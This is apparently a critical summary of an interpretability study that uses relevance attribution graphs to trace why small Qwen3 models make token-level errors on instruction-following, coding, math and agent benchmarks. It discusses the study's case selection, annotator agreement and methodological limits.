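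One graph shows an error by the model Qwen3 0.6B. The model had repeated a request in full, as instructed, and should then have opened its answer with an angle bracket, but it wrote "First", the word that follows the request in the prompt. The mistake was puzzling because the earlier bracket in the prompt had strong relevance for the correct choice. In the graph, relevance for the bracket doubled at layer 16 and briefly exceeded that for "First", but three later layers then added more support for "First" than for the bracket.

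The researchers analyzed a failure only if replacing one token put the model back on a correct course, which left between 17% and 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The appendix reports only 57 usable cases on three of the four benchmarks, although these percentages imply about 145. The rule favors failures with a single turning point and excludes those that build up over several steps.

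Relevance on the input tokens alone explained most of the usable cases in instruction following, coding and agent tasks. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model was computing 1.0175 to the 20th power and, after "1.4", produced 0 as the next digit instead of 1. A graph of whole token vectors can show which earlier tokens contributed to this digit, but not how the model did the calculation.

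The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. In one example, Qwen3 0.6B inserted a comma despite an instruction not to use any. The word "commas" had no relevance against the mistake in that model, but it did in the larger Qwen3 4B. This diagnosis depends on people deciding which tokens should have mattered, so it has the same problem as choosing heads by linguistic role. Two annotators agreed on the type of failure in 39% to 58% of cases before they discussed their definitions, and in 83% of cases on the coding benchmark afterward.

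The researchers also found that relevance in favor of the wrong token fell as models grew larger, and they take this as evidence that larger models correct the mistakes for the right reasons. Part of the fall is automatic, because relevance divides up the score difference between the two tokens and so has to shrink when a better model prefers the correct one. The more informative finding is that the instructions themselves counted against the mistake in the larger models but not in the smallest.

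The token scores passed the masking test described earlier, but the researchers did not patch the graph's nodes to check whether changing them would alter the answer. They also looked for distinct types of failure in the structure of 23 graphs and found no clearly separate groups, so a person still has to interpret each graph.
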